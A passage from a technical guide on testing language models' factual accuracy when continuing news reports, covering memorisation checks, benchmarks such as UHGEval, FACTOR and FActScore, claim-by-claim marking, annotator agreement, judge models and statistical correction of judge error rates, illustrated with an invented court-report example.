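Freeman and colleagues, who compared five measures of similarity, use "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and "a crown on a dog" to illustrate why the run must be unbroken. If gaps are allowed, the two share "crown o a dog", which looks like a lot of copying. Without gaps, the longest shared run of letters is "rown". In one of their experiments with GPT-4, the longest unbroken run averaged 33 characters for ordinary articles and 65 for articles that the *New York Times* had listed in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

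Short runs of matching text occur by chance, so the check needs a threshold. *LLMs and Memorization* (2024) cites earlier research that found no chance matches longer than about 100 characters in newspaper text. It treats anything over 160 characters (about 25 to 30 English words) as memorised, a limit chosen partly for legal reasons. Runs of 100 to 160 characters are worth checking by eye, because they could be a long official title or a quotation that many outlets carried. Articles from after the cutoff also provide a baseline for chance matches, since the model can't have memorised them.

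Averages can hide memorisation. Ishihara and Takahashi trained a small model on Nikkei articles and counted how many characters of its output matched the hidden text before the first difference. After 60 passes through the training data, its average match was 0.87 characters, compared with 0.88 for a general model about ten times as large with no special training on Nikkei articles. But the longest match was 48 characters for the Nikkei model and 18 for the general one. The tester should therefore look at the longest matches, article by article, and report memorised continuations separately instead of counting them as successes.

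A clean result does not prove that the model has never seen the article. Freeman and colleagues found that GPT and Claude models had refusal training and output filters that blocked verbatim copies of memorised articles. Refusals and outputs that break off suddenly therefore need their own category. The check also misses cases where a model remembers the facts and puts them in its own words. The only evidence of this is the comparison between old and new articles.

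### Keeping the remainder as reference text

The tester should store the rest of each article, its publication date and any later correction, because newspapers make mistakes too. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, used newspaper corrections to classify human errors, then tested whether models could find such errors. On artificial test cases, GPT-5.4 scored only 52% on F1, which combines the share of wrong words found with the share of flagged words that were wrong. Having a model proofread the reference text therefore can't replace looking up the corrections.

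### UHGEval, a test from 2023

Liang and colleagues' UHGEval is the closest published precedent, although its models are long out of date. They started with 737,766 Chinese news articles from 2015 to 2017 and filtered them by length and type, which left 25,005. The text after each article's opening served as the reference. Five models with between 6 and 20 billion parameters wrote the continuations, which averaged fewer than 50 characters.

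To find continuations with errors, they devised a measure called keyword precision. GPT-3.5-Turbo lists the important words and phrases in a continuation, and each one counts as a match if it appears in exactly the same form in the reference text:

keyword precision = keywords that appear in the reference text / all keywords in the continuation

One article reported that consumers in Jiangsu province had chosen their 100 favourite green foods. The actual next sentence said that 61 of the winning producers had signed an integrity pact. A model wrote instead that Jiangsu was one of the country's most developed provinces for green food production. Three of the six keywords in the model's sentence ("Jiangsu", "national" and "green food production") appeared in the reference text and three ("developed", "province" and "one of") did not, so its keyword precision was 50%.

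For each article, a separate model scored five candidate continuations for fluency. Liang and colleagues took the three most fluent and kept the one with the lowest keyword precision. This gave them 17,714 candidates (17,503 according to an appendix). GPT-4 then compared each keyword with the original article, labelled it reasonable or unreasonable, and explained any objection. It flagged 8,314 continuations. Nine annotators with master's degrees in journalism rechecked these over 22 days and kept 5,141.

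The annotators marked the fewest words whose replacement would make the sentence correct, a rule that other testers could well adopt. If a sentence calls *Journey to the West* an American novel, they would mark only "American". Without such a rule, one annotator might mark the title, another the nationality and a third both.

Liang and colleagues used the finished dataset to test eleven models on several tasks. In three of the tasks, the models had to judge text using only the article's opening and their own knowledge. Half the examples were sound, so guessing would score 50%.

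| Task | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-4, November 2023 | The other nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a keyword is realistic | 70.0% | 69.5% | 49.6–53.7% |
| Judge whether a whole continuation is realistic | 57.4% | 57.4% | 43.9–55.0% |
| Choose the sound continuation from two | 55.2% | 60.4% | 43.6–57.9% |

Most of the models did little better than random guessing. GPT-4's lead on keywords may be somewhat inflated, because the June version of GPT-4 labelled the items and the annotators discarded those where they disagreed with it. GPT-4 had therefore already judged every remaining item correctly at least once, with access to the article.

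The dataset was also flawed because an early oversight meant that one model, Baichuan, wrote two-thirds of the continuations. When Liang and colleagues recalculated the results with equal numbers from each model, most scores rose slightly, and the November GPT-4 chose the sound continuation 65.3% of the time.

That version's accuracy in choosing between continuations also varied with the type of news. It was 68.7% for science, technology and health, 62.0% for sport and economics, 60.2% for politics, law, the military and education, and 54.8% for general news, which included social affairs and accidents. There is no separate figure for crime. A court report could have been classed as law and an ordinary burglary as general news, so the results are only weak evidence that crime stories were hard.

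All eleven models also wrote their own continuations, and their average keyword precision ranged from 24.5% to 34.4%. Liang and colleagues suggest that Aquila-34B, the top scorer, may have benefited from writing less, but GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote even less and scored 27.7%. The models differed little in average BERTScore, which estimates how close two texts are in meaning, with all of them between 64.9% and 69.0%.

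None of these numbers is an error rate for news continuations. Annotators confirmed 25% to 31% of the keywords in the finished dataset as hallucinated, depending on the type of news, but that isn't an error rate for news continuations either, because Liang and colleagues deliberately collected continuations with errors. For example, if the three most fluent continuations of an article have keyword precisions of 70%, 50% and 20%, the procedure selects the one with 20%, and it drops the article if GPT-4 detects no errors in that continuation.

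The share of candidates that survived, 5,141 out of 17,714 or 29%, doesn't give the natural error rate either. The ranking step pushes the share up, but it also falls because the annotators never saw errors that GPT-4 had missed and removed some items for other reasons, such as repeating the opening. To get a natural rate, a tester has to mark every output, or a random sample of them, including the ones that look fine.

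### True details that the article leaves out

The Jiangsu example shows the main flaw of continuation tests, which is that they can count a true statement as an error because the article doesn't support it. GPT-4 labelled "developed" unreasonable because it found no evidence for it in the article, and the annotators kept the label. But the article was about something else, and Jiangsu may well have been a leading province for green food.

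The same thing could easily happen with the pharmacy burglary. A model might write that burglary of a commercial building carries a maximum sentence of ten years in England and Wales. That is true, and readers might want to know it, but the rest of the report doesn't mention it, so it would score close to zero on keyword precision. Low scores for such statements discourage the kind of background that a model can add responsibly.

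Keyword matching can also miss a serious error. Suppose the model writes that Daniel Marsh was found guilty and left court on bail, and the extracted keywords are "Daniel Marsh", "guilty" and "bail". This libellous sentence scores 100% because all three keywords appear in the rest of the real article, where Marsh pleaded *not* guilty.

Using a judge model does not solve the problem if its instructions are based on the same assumption. In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025), a judge model scores continuations from 1 to 5 for incorrect or fabricated information "not present in the ground truth", and the top score requires complete agreement with the original. A true addition would probably lose marks there too. Measuring overall similarity to the original is no better, since *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* found that an article's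 similarity to the human-written version was not a reliable sign of its quality.

The test should count contradicted claims, which the reference text shows to be wrong, separately from unsupported claims, which it neither confirms nor refutes. The error rate can then be given as a range. Suppose a model's continuations contain 40 checkable claims, of which the reference text supports 10 and contradicts 12, leaving 18 unsupported. The error rate is 12/40, or 30%, if all the unsupported claims are true, and 30/40, or 75%, if they are all false.

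Checking a random sample of the unsupported claims against other reports or court records narrows the range. If a third of the sample turns out to be true, the estimate becomes 24/40, or 60%. A minor local case may have no other reports, and then publishing the range is more honest than picking a number within it. Articles with long, detailed remainders help because they confirm or contradict more of the claims. A two-sentence court brief is a poor reference text for a 300-word continuation.

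### Tests that fix the facts in advance

Another way to avoid unsupported claims is to decide beforehand which fact to test. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues did this with a method called FACTOR in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023). They took one sentence from an article and had a language model write three false versions of it with small changes. For the Northfield report, the true sentence might be "Daniel Marsh pleaded not guilty and left court on bail", and one false version might be "Daniel Marsh pleaded guilty and left court on bail".

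The tested model writes nothing. Software feeds it the article up to that point, t, followed by each of the four sentences in turn, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each. Since longer sentences naturally have lower probabilities, the score is an average per token:

score of sentence c = log p(c | t) / |c|

where |c| is the number of tokens in the sentence. The model passes if the true sentence has the highest score, and guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Because each false version contradicts a known fact, a true detail can't count as an error merely because the article omits it. Muhlgay and colleagues checked a sample from the news version and found that 98.3% of the supposedly false sentences really were false.

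News-FACTOR has 1,036 examples from Reuters articles. The best of the original models, OPT-66B, got 68.1% right. Models did better on news than on Wikipedia or expert answers. Muhlgay and colleagues suspect this is because the earlier part of a news article often contains clues to what comes next.

In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral-7B scored 75.9% on News-FACTOR without the paper's improvements and 76.3% with the best of them. LLaMA-65B, a much larger but older model, scored 62.8% without them. On the Wikipedia version, LLaMA scored higher, with 72.1% to Mistral's 60.6%. Mistral may have done better only on the news because its training data covered those events, so these results are not good evidence of progress on unseen stories.

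Muhlgay and colleagues also tested whether the multiple-choice score predicts what models write freely, though only on Wikipedia text. They gave two models the article and the start of the chosen sentence, stopping just before the words that the false version changed. Even so, 54% of OPT-66B's continuations and nearly 60% of GPT-J 6B's did not address the fact. When OPT-66B did address it, it was right 46.6% of the time if it had preferred the true sentence in the multiple-choice test, and 4.6% of the time if it hadn't.

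The score is therefore some evidence of how the model writes freely. But a model that gives a higher probability to a supplied true sentence may still write a false one when it writes freely, and the method cannot measure how often the model would mention the fact at all. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

Glockner and colleagues addressed memorisation instead, by using fictional news. GPT-4o wrote 15 timelines of ten events each, and 1,800 articles about them, with invented people and organisations. Because the events never happened, no model could have read about them in training. Models answered multiple-choice questions from the articles, and each question had seven options, including one saying that it could not be answered. For many questions, Glockner and colleagues made that option correct by removing an article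 that contained a necessary fact.

Qwen2.5-32B, the best model to take the full test, correctly answered 79.4% of the questions that required it to combine two facts. When one or both facts were missing, it recognised only 41.7% of the questions as unanswerable. The hardest cases were when the articles still contained the answer but not its link to the person or organisation in question. Models usually answered these as if nothing were missing.

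A model can't answer questions about invented events from memory, but it can still guess well. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo some of the questions, each with four possible answers, but none of the articles. It got 53.6% of the two-fact questions right, when chance was 25%. They suspect it assigned higher probability to the right answers because a related model had written the questions and answers. It had no such advantage on questions about the time between two events, where it scored 24.4%.

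NeoQA can show whether a model detects a gap in its evidence, but it lists "unanswerable" as an answer choice. A model continuing a news report must leave out a missing detail without being offered that option. A tester can adapt NeoQA's approach to continuation by leaving a gap in the reporter's notes. If the notes record that two men appeared in court and one pleaded not guilty, but not which one, a careful continuation would leave the plea unattributed or include a question about whose it was.

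## Marking the output claim by claim, by hand and by machine

A continuation of the Northfield report might give the right court and the wrong plea, so an editor would learn little from one mark for the whole text. Markers therefore split each output into atomic claims, the smallest statements a person can check separately, and mark each one. A sentence is usually too large a unit. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split up biographies written by an early ChatGPT. The average sentence held 4.4 separate facts, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

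People who mark whole texts also let errors through. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of summaries, each of which people had labelled as faithful or not. In theory, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues had five judge models (language models that mark other models' output) mark every sentence, and compared the results with the human labels. In two of the collections, for all five judges, the human labels followed the average of the sentence marks more closely than the worst mark. In the other two, this held for three of the five judges. An annotator then rechecked 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries people had labelled faithful, and found errors in 61.

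### Splitting the text

Two careful people can split the same text into different facts. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, ask how many facts there are in "The dog was brown and very tall". They had people and language models split German administrative documents into facts. Agreement still varied widely after several rounds of work on the guidelines, especially over how finely to divide conditions and statements joined by "and". Min and colleagues gave their annotators a model's list of facts to start from, and the annotators merged facts in 34% of cases and split them in 18%.

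The way output is split affects every score, because the number of claims is the denominator. If a model calls the defendant Daniel Reeves when he is Daniel Marsh, a marker who counts the forename and surname separately will credit the model with a correct forename. A workable rule for court reports is to count one claim for each detail a reporter would ask for, such as the defendant's name, age, address or plea. One person should split the output into claims, and both markers should then work from the same list.

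Claims that are too small lose their context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments". Without the year and the exclusion, nobody can check the figure properly. But if they stay in the claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim wrong even when the population is right. TriQua counts the core statement and each qualifier as separate units, so a wrong year makes only one of the three units wrong. On 157 biographies, its scores were slightly closer to human scores than those of VeriScore, which keeps the qualifiers inside the claim, and its average error was about 4% to 10% smaller.

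Partial credit is less suitable for court news. If the plea is wrong, "He pleaded guilty at Northfield Crown Court on Tuesday" would still earn two units out of three for the court and the day, although the plea is the main news. It is better to make the plea its own claim and list the court and the day separately. This also helps with automatic marking, since an error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models tended to accept multi-part claims when the evidence supported only part of them.

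Each claim also has to make sense on its own. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) edited claims from model-written news stories by hand, replacing pronouns with names and adding times and places where the context made them clear. They dropped statements too vague to check, such as that a tennis player "had a great match". In a court report, it is safer to replace "he" with "the defendant" than with the name the model gave, because a wrong surname would make every later claim about him wrong too.

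### A mark, a kind and a severity

Each claim is marked as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the reference text, which here is the whole real article, including the opening. FActScore combines the last two marks into "not supported", which works better for its biographies than it would for news. Min and colleagues took 30 "not supported" claims from the output of PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web, and compared them with Wikipedia. Specific sentences contradicted 43% of them. Another 23% counted as errors because Wikipedia would probably have mentioned them if they were true. That is a fair assumption about an actor's best-known films, but not about details missing from a short court report.

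The marker then records what kind of detail the claim contains. The examples below show how a model could get each kind wrong in a fuller version of the Northfield report.

| Kind | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Identity | Daniel Marsh becomes Daniel Reeves |
| Role | The pharmacist who called the police becomes the defendant |
| Charge | Burglary becomes robbery |
| Stage of proceedings | A not-guilty plea becomes an admission |
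| Sentence | A man awaiting trial receives a jail term |
| Date or place | The trial moves from 9 September to 19 September |
| Words of a quotation | A police officer says something that no one said |
| Speaker | The prosecutor's words come from the judge |
| Attribution loss | "The prosecutor said Marsh broke a window" becomes "Marsh broke a window" |

Sorting errors by kind helps to show what needs fixing. A model that often invents quotations may need a different instruction, while one that confuses speakers may be misreading the notes it receives. Sorting also shows whether the overall score improved because the model got more of the important details right.

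Severity needs its own column because FActScore, like most such scores, gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong street name lowers the score as much as a false report that someone confessed. Three levels are enough. An error is serious if it could damage an identifiable person's reputation or misstates the outcome of a case, moderate if a newspaper would print a correction for it, and minor if it would mislead hardly any readers. For an unsupported claim, the marker records how severe the error would be if the claim were false.

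### Scoring the Northfield continuation

Suppose a model receives the opening about the pharmacy burglary and writes:

> Daniel Reeves, 34, of Mill Lane, admitted the burglary at Northfield Crown Court and was jailed for four years. Detective Sergeant Karen Hill, who led the investigation, said: "Reeves gave no thought to the patients who rely on this pharmacy."

In the real remainder, Daniel Marsh pleaded not guilty, left court on bail and will stand trial on 9 September. The marked claims look like this:

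| Claim | Mark | Kind | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defendant is 34 | Supported, repeats the opening | Identity | – |
| He appeared at Northfield Crown Court | Supported, repeats the opening | Date or place | – |
| His name is Daniel Reeves | Contradicted | Identity | Serious |
| He lives in Mill Lane | Unsupported | Identity | Serious |
| He admitted the burglary | Contradicted | Stage of proceedings | Serious |
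| The court jailed him for four years | Contradicted | Sentence | Serious |
| Detective Sergeant Karen Hill led the investigation | Unsupported | Role | Moderate |
| Hill said the quoted words | Unsupported | Words of a quotation | Serious |

Claim precision is the share of checkable claims that the reference text supports:

claim precision = supported claims / all checkable claims

Claim precision here is 2/8, or 25%. Both supported claims come from the opening, which the model was given, so a model could raise the overall figure by repeating more of the opening. The reference text supports none of the six claims the model added, so claim precision on new claims is 0%. The error rate on new claims lies between 50%, if the address, officer and quotation are all real, and 100%, if they are all invented.

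Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that scores of this type are easy to inflate. Repeating "Biden is a human" ten times in a biography of Joe Biden can earn a perfect score, and models trained to write obvious or repetitive text reached over 80% while conveying almost nothing. Their remedy filters the claims before anyone checks them. It removes any claim that follows from another one on the list, and gives more weight to claims that are hard to guess from a set of obvious statements about the subject:

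weight of claim c = −log P(c | obvious statements)

A claim that is certain given those statements has P = 1 and therefore a weight of zero. In a continuation test, the opening can serve as the obvious statements. The claims about the age and the court then get zero weight, and the Northfield continuation scores zero. A human marker can also exclude repeated claims by labelling them, as in the table.

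The three contradicted claims are not entirely separate mistakes, since the jail term follows from the guilty plea. Min and colleagues have an "irrelevant" label for facts that depend on an earlier unsupported one. A newspaper should still count the false jail term, because it would be another false statement in print. But adding up errors exaggerates how often the model makes a new mistake, so the main figure should be the share of articles with at least one serious error. Min and colleagues also recommend publishing the average number of facts and how often the model declined to answer, because a model can get a high score by saying very little.

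### How far two markers agree

Two people should separately mark at least some of the outputs. The simplest measure of their agreement is the share of claims they mark the same way. In the FActScore study, two people marked a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on which system had written the biographies.

Raw agreement can look high when most claims have the same mark. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement, A, with the agreement expected by chance, C:

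κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Suppose two markers agree on 90% of claims, and each marks 80% as supported and 20% as not supported. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of claims by chance alone. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Experts can disagree widely at first. *FaithBench* (2024), by Bao, Li and colleagues, had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, mark difficult summaries, first alone and then after discussion. First-round agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was as low as 0 in some cases. After discussion, it was 0.75 for telling clean summaries from clearly faulty ones, but only 0.58 when borderline cases had their own category.

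Finer categories usually leave more room for disagreement. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) had two people label pairs of news articles by whether and how one depended on the other. The two labellers agreed on all 100 decisions about whether one article depended on the other, but on only 84 of the exact labels. Markers of court reports will probably agree more on whether a claim is wrong than on its kind or severity, so each column needs its own agreement figure. That figure should be calculated before the markers discuss their differences, because afterwards it partly measures how willing they were to give way.

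Many disagreements are about how much a marker may infer. Min and colleagues mention a cricketer whose biography put his Test debut in March 2018. According to Wikipedia, England called him up on 16 March and he made his debut in the second Test, so a marker would have to infer the month of the debut. Written rules can settle the common cases in advance, for example that "admitted the burglary" may count as a guilty plea but "helped police with their inquiries" should not count as an arrest.

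### When the markers find no errors

A model may make serious errors even if a sample of its articles contains none. If serious errors occur in a share p of articles, the chance of finding none in n articles is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 100 articles without a serious error, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is therefore about 3%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 articles without a serious error.

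The rule of three is common in drug safety, where a trial may record no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and also considers how thorough the search for harm was. Thoroughness matters for markers too. If they notice only 80% of serious errors and find none in 100 articles, the true rate could be as high as 3/(0.8 × 100), or 3.75%.

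*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. A group of 25 local court reports is slightly too small for the shortcut, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 11%. The number n should count articles, not claims or outputs.

### Entailment models

Marking by hand is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have each biography marked, and the biographies contained 26 to 41 facts on average. At that price, marking 3,000 outputs would cost about $12,000. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the work.

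One option is an entailment model, which is usually small and needs little computing power. It takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. These outcomes correspond to the labels supported, contradicted and unsupported. To check a claim, software splits the reference text into sentences or longer passages, pairs each one with the claim and keeps the highest support score. The claim passes if that score is above a threshold.

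Short passages can leave out the evidence needed to check a claim. "Daniel Marsh will stand trial on 9 September" is true, but the sentence with the date refers to him only as "He", and his name is in the sentence before. Longer passages solve this problem but give the model more text in which to find a misleading match.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared such detectors with larger general models on four sets of summaries. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries a detector flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing scores 50%. They tested each detector both on whole summaries and claim by claim.

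| Detector | Parameters | Whole summary | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| MiniCheck-Roberta-L | 355 million | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| o3-mini-high | undisclosed | 75.0–76.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 76.6–77.4% | 73.0% |

Splitting helped the two smallest detectors and slightly hurt the others. The comparison is inconclusive because the large models had different instructions in the two columns, and another model did the splitting and may have made mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also found errors in texts that people had labelled favourably in several collections, including AggreFact, one of the four datasets used here. Even where splitting doesn't improve accuracy, it shows which claim failed, which a tester needs to know to record the error's kind and severity.

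Small detectors have since improved. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that gives an explanation with each verdict. Across 12 tasks, it outperformed much larger general models, including GPT-5.2 and o3.

### FActScore, step by step

FActScore was designed for biographies, with Wikipedia as the reference text. The automatic version works like this:

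1. The tested model receives the request "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. Software sets aside any refusals.
2. A language model breaks each sentence of the answer into atomic facts.
3. For each fact, a search program finds the most relevant passages in Wikipedia.
4. A judge model receives the passages, the fact and the question "True or False?"
5. The score for one biography is the share of its facts that the judge accepts, and the model's score is the average over all the biographies it wrote.

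In the notation of the paper, the score for an answer y is

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[a is supported by C]

where A is the list of facts in y, C is the reference text, and the bracket counts 1 for each supported fact a and 0 for each of the others. This is claim precision under another name, and it has nothing to do with keyword precision, which only looks for matching words.

Min and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human marking. The models are from 2022 and 2023, but the comparison shows how much the judge depends on having a text to check the claims against.

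| Biographies written by | Human marking | ChatGPT as judge, no passages | ChatGPT as judge, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

Without the passages, the judge accepted about twice as many of InstructGPT's facts as the human markers did. With the passages, its scores were much closer but still too high, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts. Another version, built on a smaller model, came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT. It was worse than the ChatGPT judge on individual facts, but its mistakes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. An accurate total therefore doesn't guarantee that the marks on individual claims are right.

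In the human marking, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, which is a concern for court news because it often involves little-known people. All three systems also made more errors towards the end of an answer, so a test that marks only the first few sentences would miss many of them.

FActScore needs some changes to work on news. The method assumes that the reference text does not contradict itself, but undated reports from different stages of a case often contradict each other. In a continuation test, the rest of the article is usually short enough to give the judge in full, which removes the search step. The judge should also have three possible answers instead of two, so that it can separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones.

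### Judge models

General-purpose models can mark text without special training. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash news articles with summaries. They asked for a brief reason, followed by the exact words in the summary that the article did not support, or "none". Software then turned the answer into a verdict. This format is useful to testers because they can check the quoted words quickly.

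The two judges matched the original human labels 86% to 89% of the time. High agreement is easier to reach on SummEval, one of the two datasets, because only 18.4% of its summaries were faulty, so a program that approved everything would have been right 81.6% of the time.

Some of the labels were probably wrong, however. Two of the researchers re-examined cases where at least one model disagreed with the label. When both models disagreed with it, the researchers sided with the models in 71% of cases on one dataset and 87% on the other. These figures probably overstate how often the models were right, because the researchers could see the models' reasons while deciding, and the models' verdicts counted as votes when the researchers could not agree. A fairer check would hide the models' answers until the person had marked the claim.

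FaithBench, a harder test from 2024, uses summaries by ten models. Bao and colleagues chose the summaries on which popular detectors disagreed most. Annotators marked each suspect passage as questionable, benign (unsupported but true or reasonable) or unwanted. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of only 58%, little better than guessing. This figure doesn't measure how well automatic marking works in general, because the summaries were chosen to be difficult and some of the ranked detectors had helped to choose them.

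Tamber and colleagues later improved on it a good deal. They left out the questionable and benign cases, which made the task clearer, and the best judge without examples reached 68.8%. They then gave the judge nine other human-marked summaries of the same article before it marked the tenth. With this method, FaithJudge, the best judge reached 84.0%. It flagged 322 of 396 faulty summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones.

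This method suits a continuation test that will run many times on the same articles. People mark the outputs of the first few models by hand, and the judge then uses these marked examples to assess each new model. The method helps less with new articles, which have no marked examples.

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tests automatic markers by adding phrases with no factual content to a summary, such as "The summary entails information in the document," and comparing the scores before and after. A tester can do the same before trusting a marker. If the score rises, the marker is responding to something other than evidence.

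### Judges that have to find their own evidence

The rest of the article leaves many claims unsupported, so a judge has to check them from memory or look for other reports. Both methods work worst on obscure stories.

Yao and colleagues studied 92 news stories that GPT-4o and GLM, a Chinese model, had written. Each story's prompt contained something false, such as the wrong date for a real tennis final or a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. The researchers extracted 1,337 claims from the stories by hand, asked the same models whether each was accurate, and checked the answers themselves with web searches.

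When GPT-4o marked the 697 claims from its own stories without searching, it gave no answer for 45% and a wrong verdict for 4.7%. It failed to properly assess 79.6% of the claims in local stories and 38.9% of those in national ones, counting non-answers and correct verdicts with faulty reasoning as failures. The local and national claims were about different events, so the gap may not be entirely due to local stories being less well documented. The model gave no answer for 56% of false claims, compared with 11% of true ones.

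The researchers then gave GPT-4o search results for the same 697 claims. Non-answers fell to 16%, and the share of fully correct assessments rose from 49% to 69%. But wrong verdicts rose to 13%. Among the claims on which GPT-4o gave a verdict, the share it got wrong rose from about 9% to 16%. Irrelevant search results accounted for 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts. When the search found nothing, GPT-4o often gave a verdict anyway. Yao and colleagues suspect that it treated the empty list as evidence that the claim was false. That inference would be unreliable for events such as minor hearings, which can take place without any website covering them.

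GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones search better. Local court news will still be hard to check, though, because better search can't find a report that doesn't exist. For these claims, "unsupported" is often the right final mark unless someone phones the court to check.

Finding many reports can also mislead a judge, because one wire story may appear in dozens of newspapers. A journalist would count those copies as one source. Metales and colleagues examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet. This figure is a minimum, since many other copies were outside their sample.

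They then tested four judges on 80 false claims about invented people, whom no model could know anything about. Each judge saw either one report of the claim or three identical reports from different invented outlets, and had to answer true or false.

| Judge | Accepted after one report | Accepted after three copies | Accepted after three copies with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
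| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models accepted claims more often when they were given copies of the same report, and the note made no significant difference. For the Gemini models, the increase in acceptance from one report to three copies was not statistically significant, but Flash already accepted nearly every claim after one report. Pro followed the note so strictly that it also rejected every true claim about the invented people. When the three reports were worded differently, Pro accepted all the false claims. None of the four models is among the strongest current ones, so the percentages may not apply to stronger models.

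A better remedy is to remove the copies before they reach the judge. Metales and colleagues grouped near-identical articles and kept only the earliest from each group. In a test with false claims inserted into real articles, this reduced the share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted from between 57% and 67% to 9%. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2.

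Comparing wording linked none of the 600 rewrites by three language models to their sources. Checking for new names, numbers and other specific details identified 81% to 91% of them, depending on the model, because these rewrites usually add none. The same check identified only 17% of articles in which journalists had reworked a shared source, because journalists tend to add their own details.

In the Northfield case, five websites might all say that Reeves admitted the burglary because they copied the same faulty report. A tester who checks the plea against those sites should count them as one source and look for the court's own record.

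### Correcting the judge's count

Even when a judge has the right evidence, the share of claims it flags can differ from the true error rate. Suppose 10,000 claims contain 500 errors, a rate of 5%. A judge that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 correct claims will flag 400 errors and 475 correct claims. In total it flags 875 claims, or 8.75%, and only about 46% of those flags are right.

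If e is the true error rate, c the share of errors that the judge catches and f the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags, then

flagged rate = c × e + f × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives the correction:

e = (flagged rate − f) / (c − f)

With the numbers above, e = (0.0875 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05, which is the true rate. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction, which comes from a 1978 method for medical screening tests.

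With this judge, the uncorrected error rate is too high when fewer than 20% of claims are wrong and too low when more than 20% are. At a true rate of 50%, for example, the judge would flag only 42.5% of claims. Uncorrected rates therefore understate the difference between good and bad models.

To find c and f, people have to mark a sample of claims that the judge has also marked. The sample must include claims that the judge passed, since its missed errors are among them. Because c and f are themselves estimates, they add uncertainty:

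variance of e ≈ [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − e)² f(1 − f)/s + e² c(1 − c)/t] / (c − f)²

Here r is the flagged rate, n is the number of claims the judge marked, and s and t are the numbers of sound and false claims in the hand-marked sample. With n = 3,000, s = 200 and t = 100, the corrected rate of 5% has a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 9%. Raising s to 1,000 narrows it to about 3% to 7%. Most of the uncertainty comes from f because nearly all the claims are sound, so a small change in f adds or removes many flags. Lee and colleagues suggest first marking about ten claims of each type, then using the results to decide which type needs more. The formula treats claims as independent, so the real interval will be wider when many come from the same articles.

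The correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because it divides by c − f. This difference, known as Youden's J, is 0.75 in the example and would be zero for a judge that flagged claims at random. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that J can also vary with the model whose output the judge is marking. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3.

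Using one model's c and f to correct another model's score can therefore produce a false difference. Suppose a second news model also has a true error rate of 5%, but writes longer sentences, and the judge wrongly flags 8% of its sound claims. The flagged rate is then 11.6%. Correcting it with the first model's figures gives 8.8%, so the second model appears to make far more errors although the two are equally accurate. In Fiedler's biology test, a shared correction put the weaker model ahead, with an interval that suggested high confidence.

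Fiedler advises estimating J separately for each model, which requires a hand-marked sample from each. If the samples show a clear difference, the tester should not share the correction. An alternative called PPI++ starts from the error rate in the model's own sample and adjusts it:

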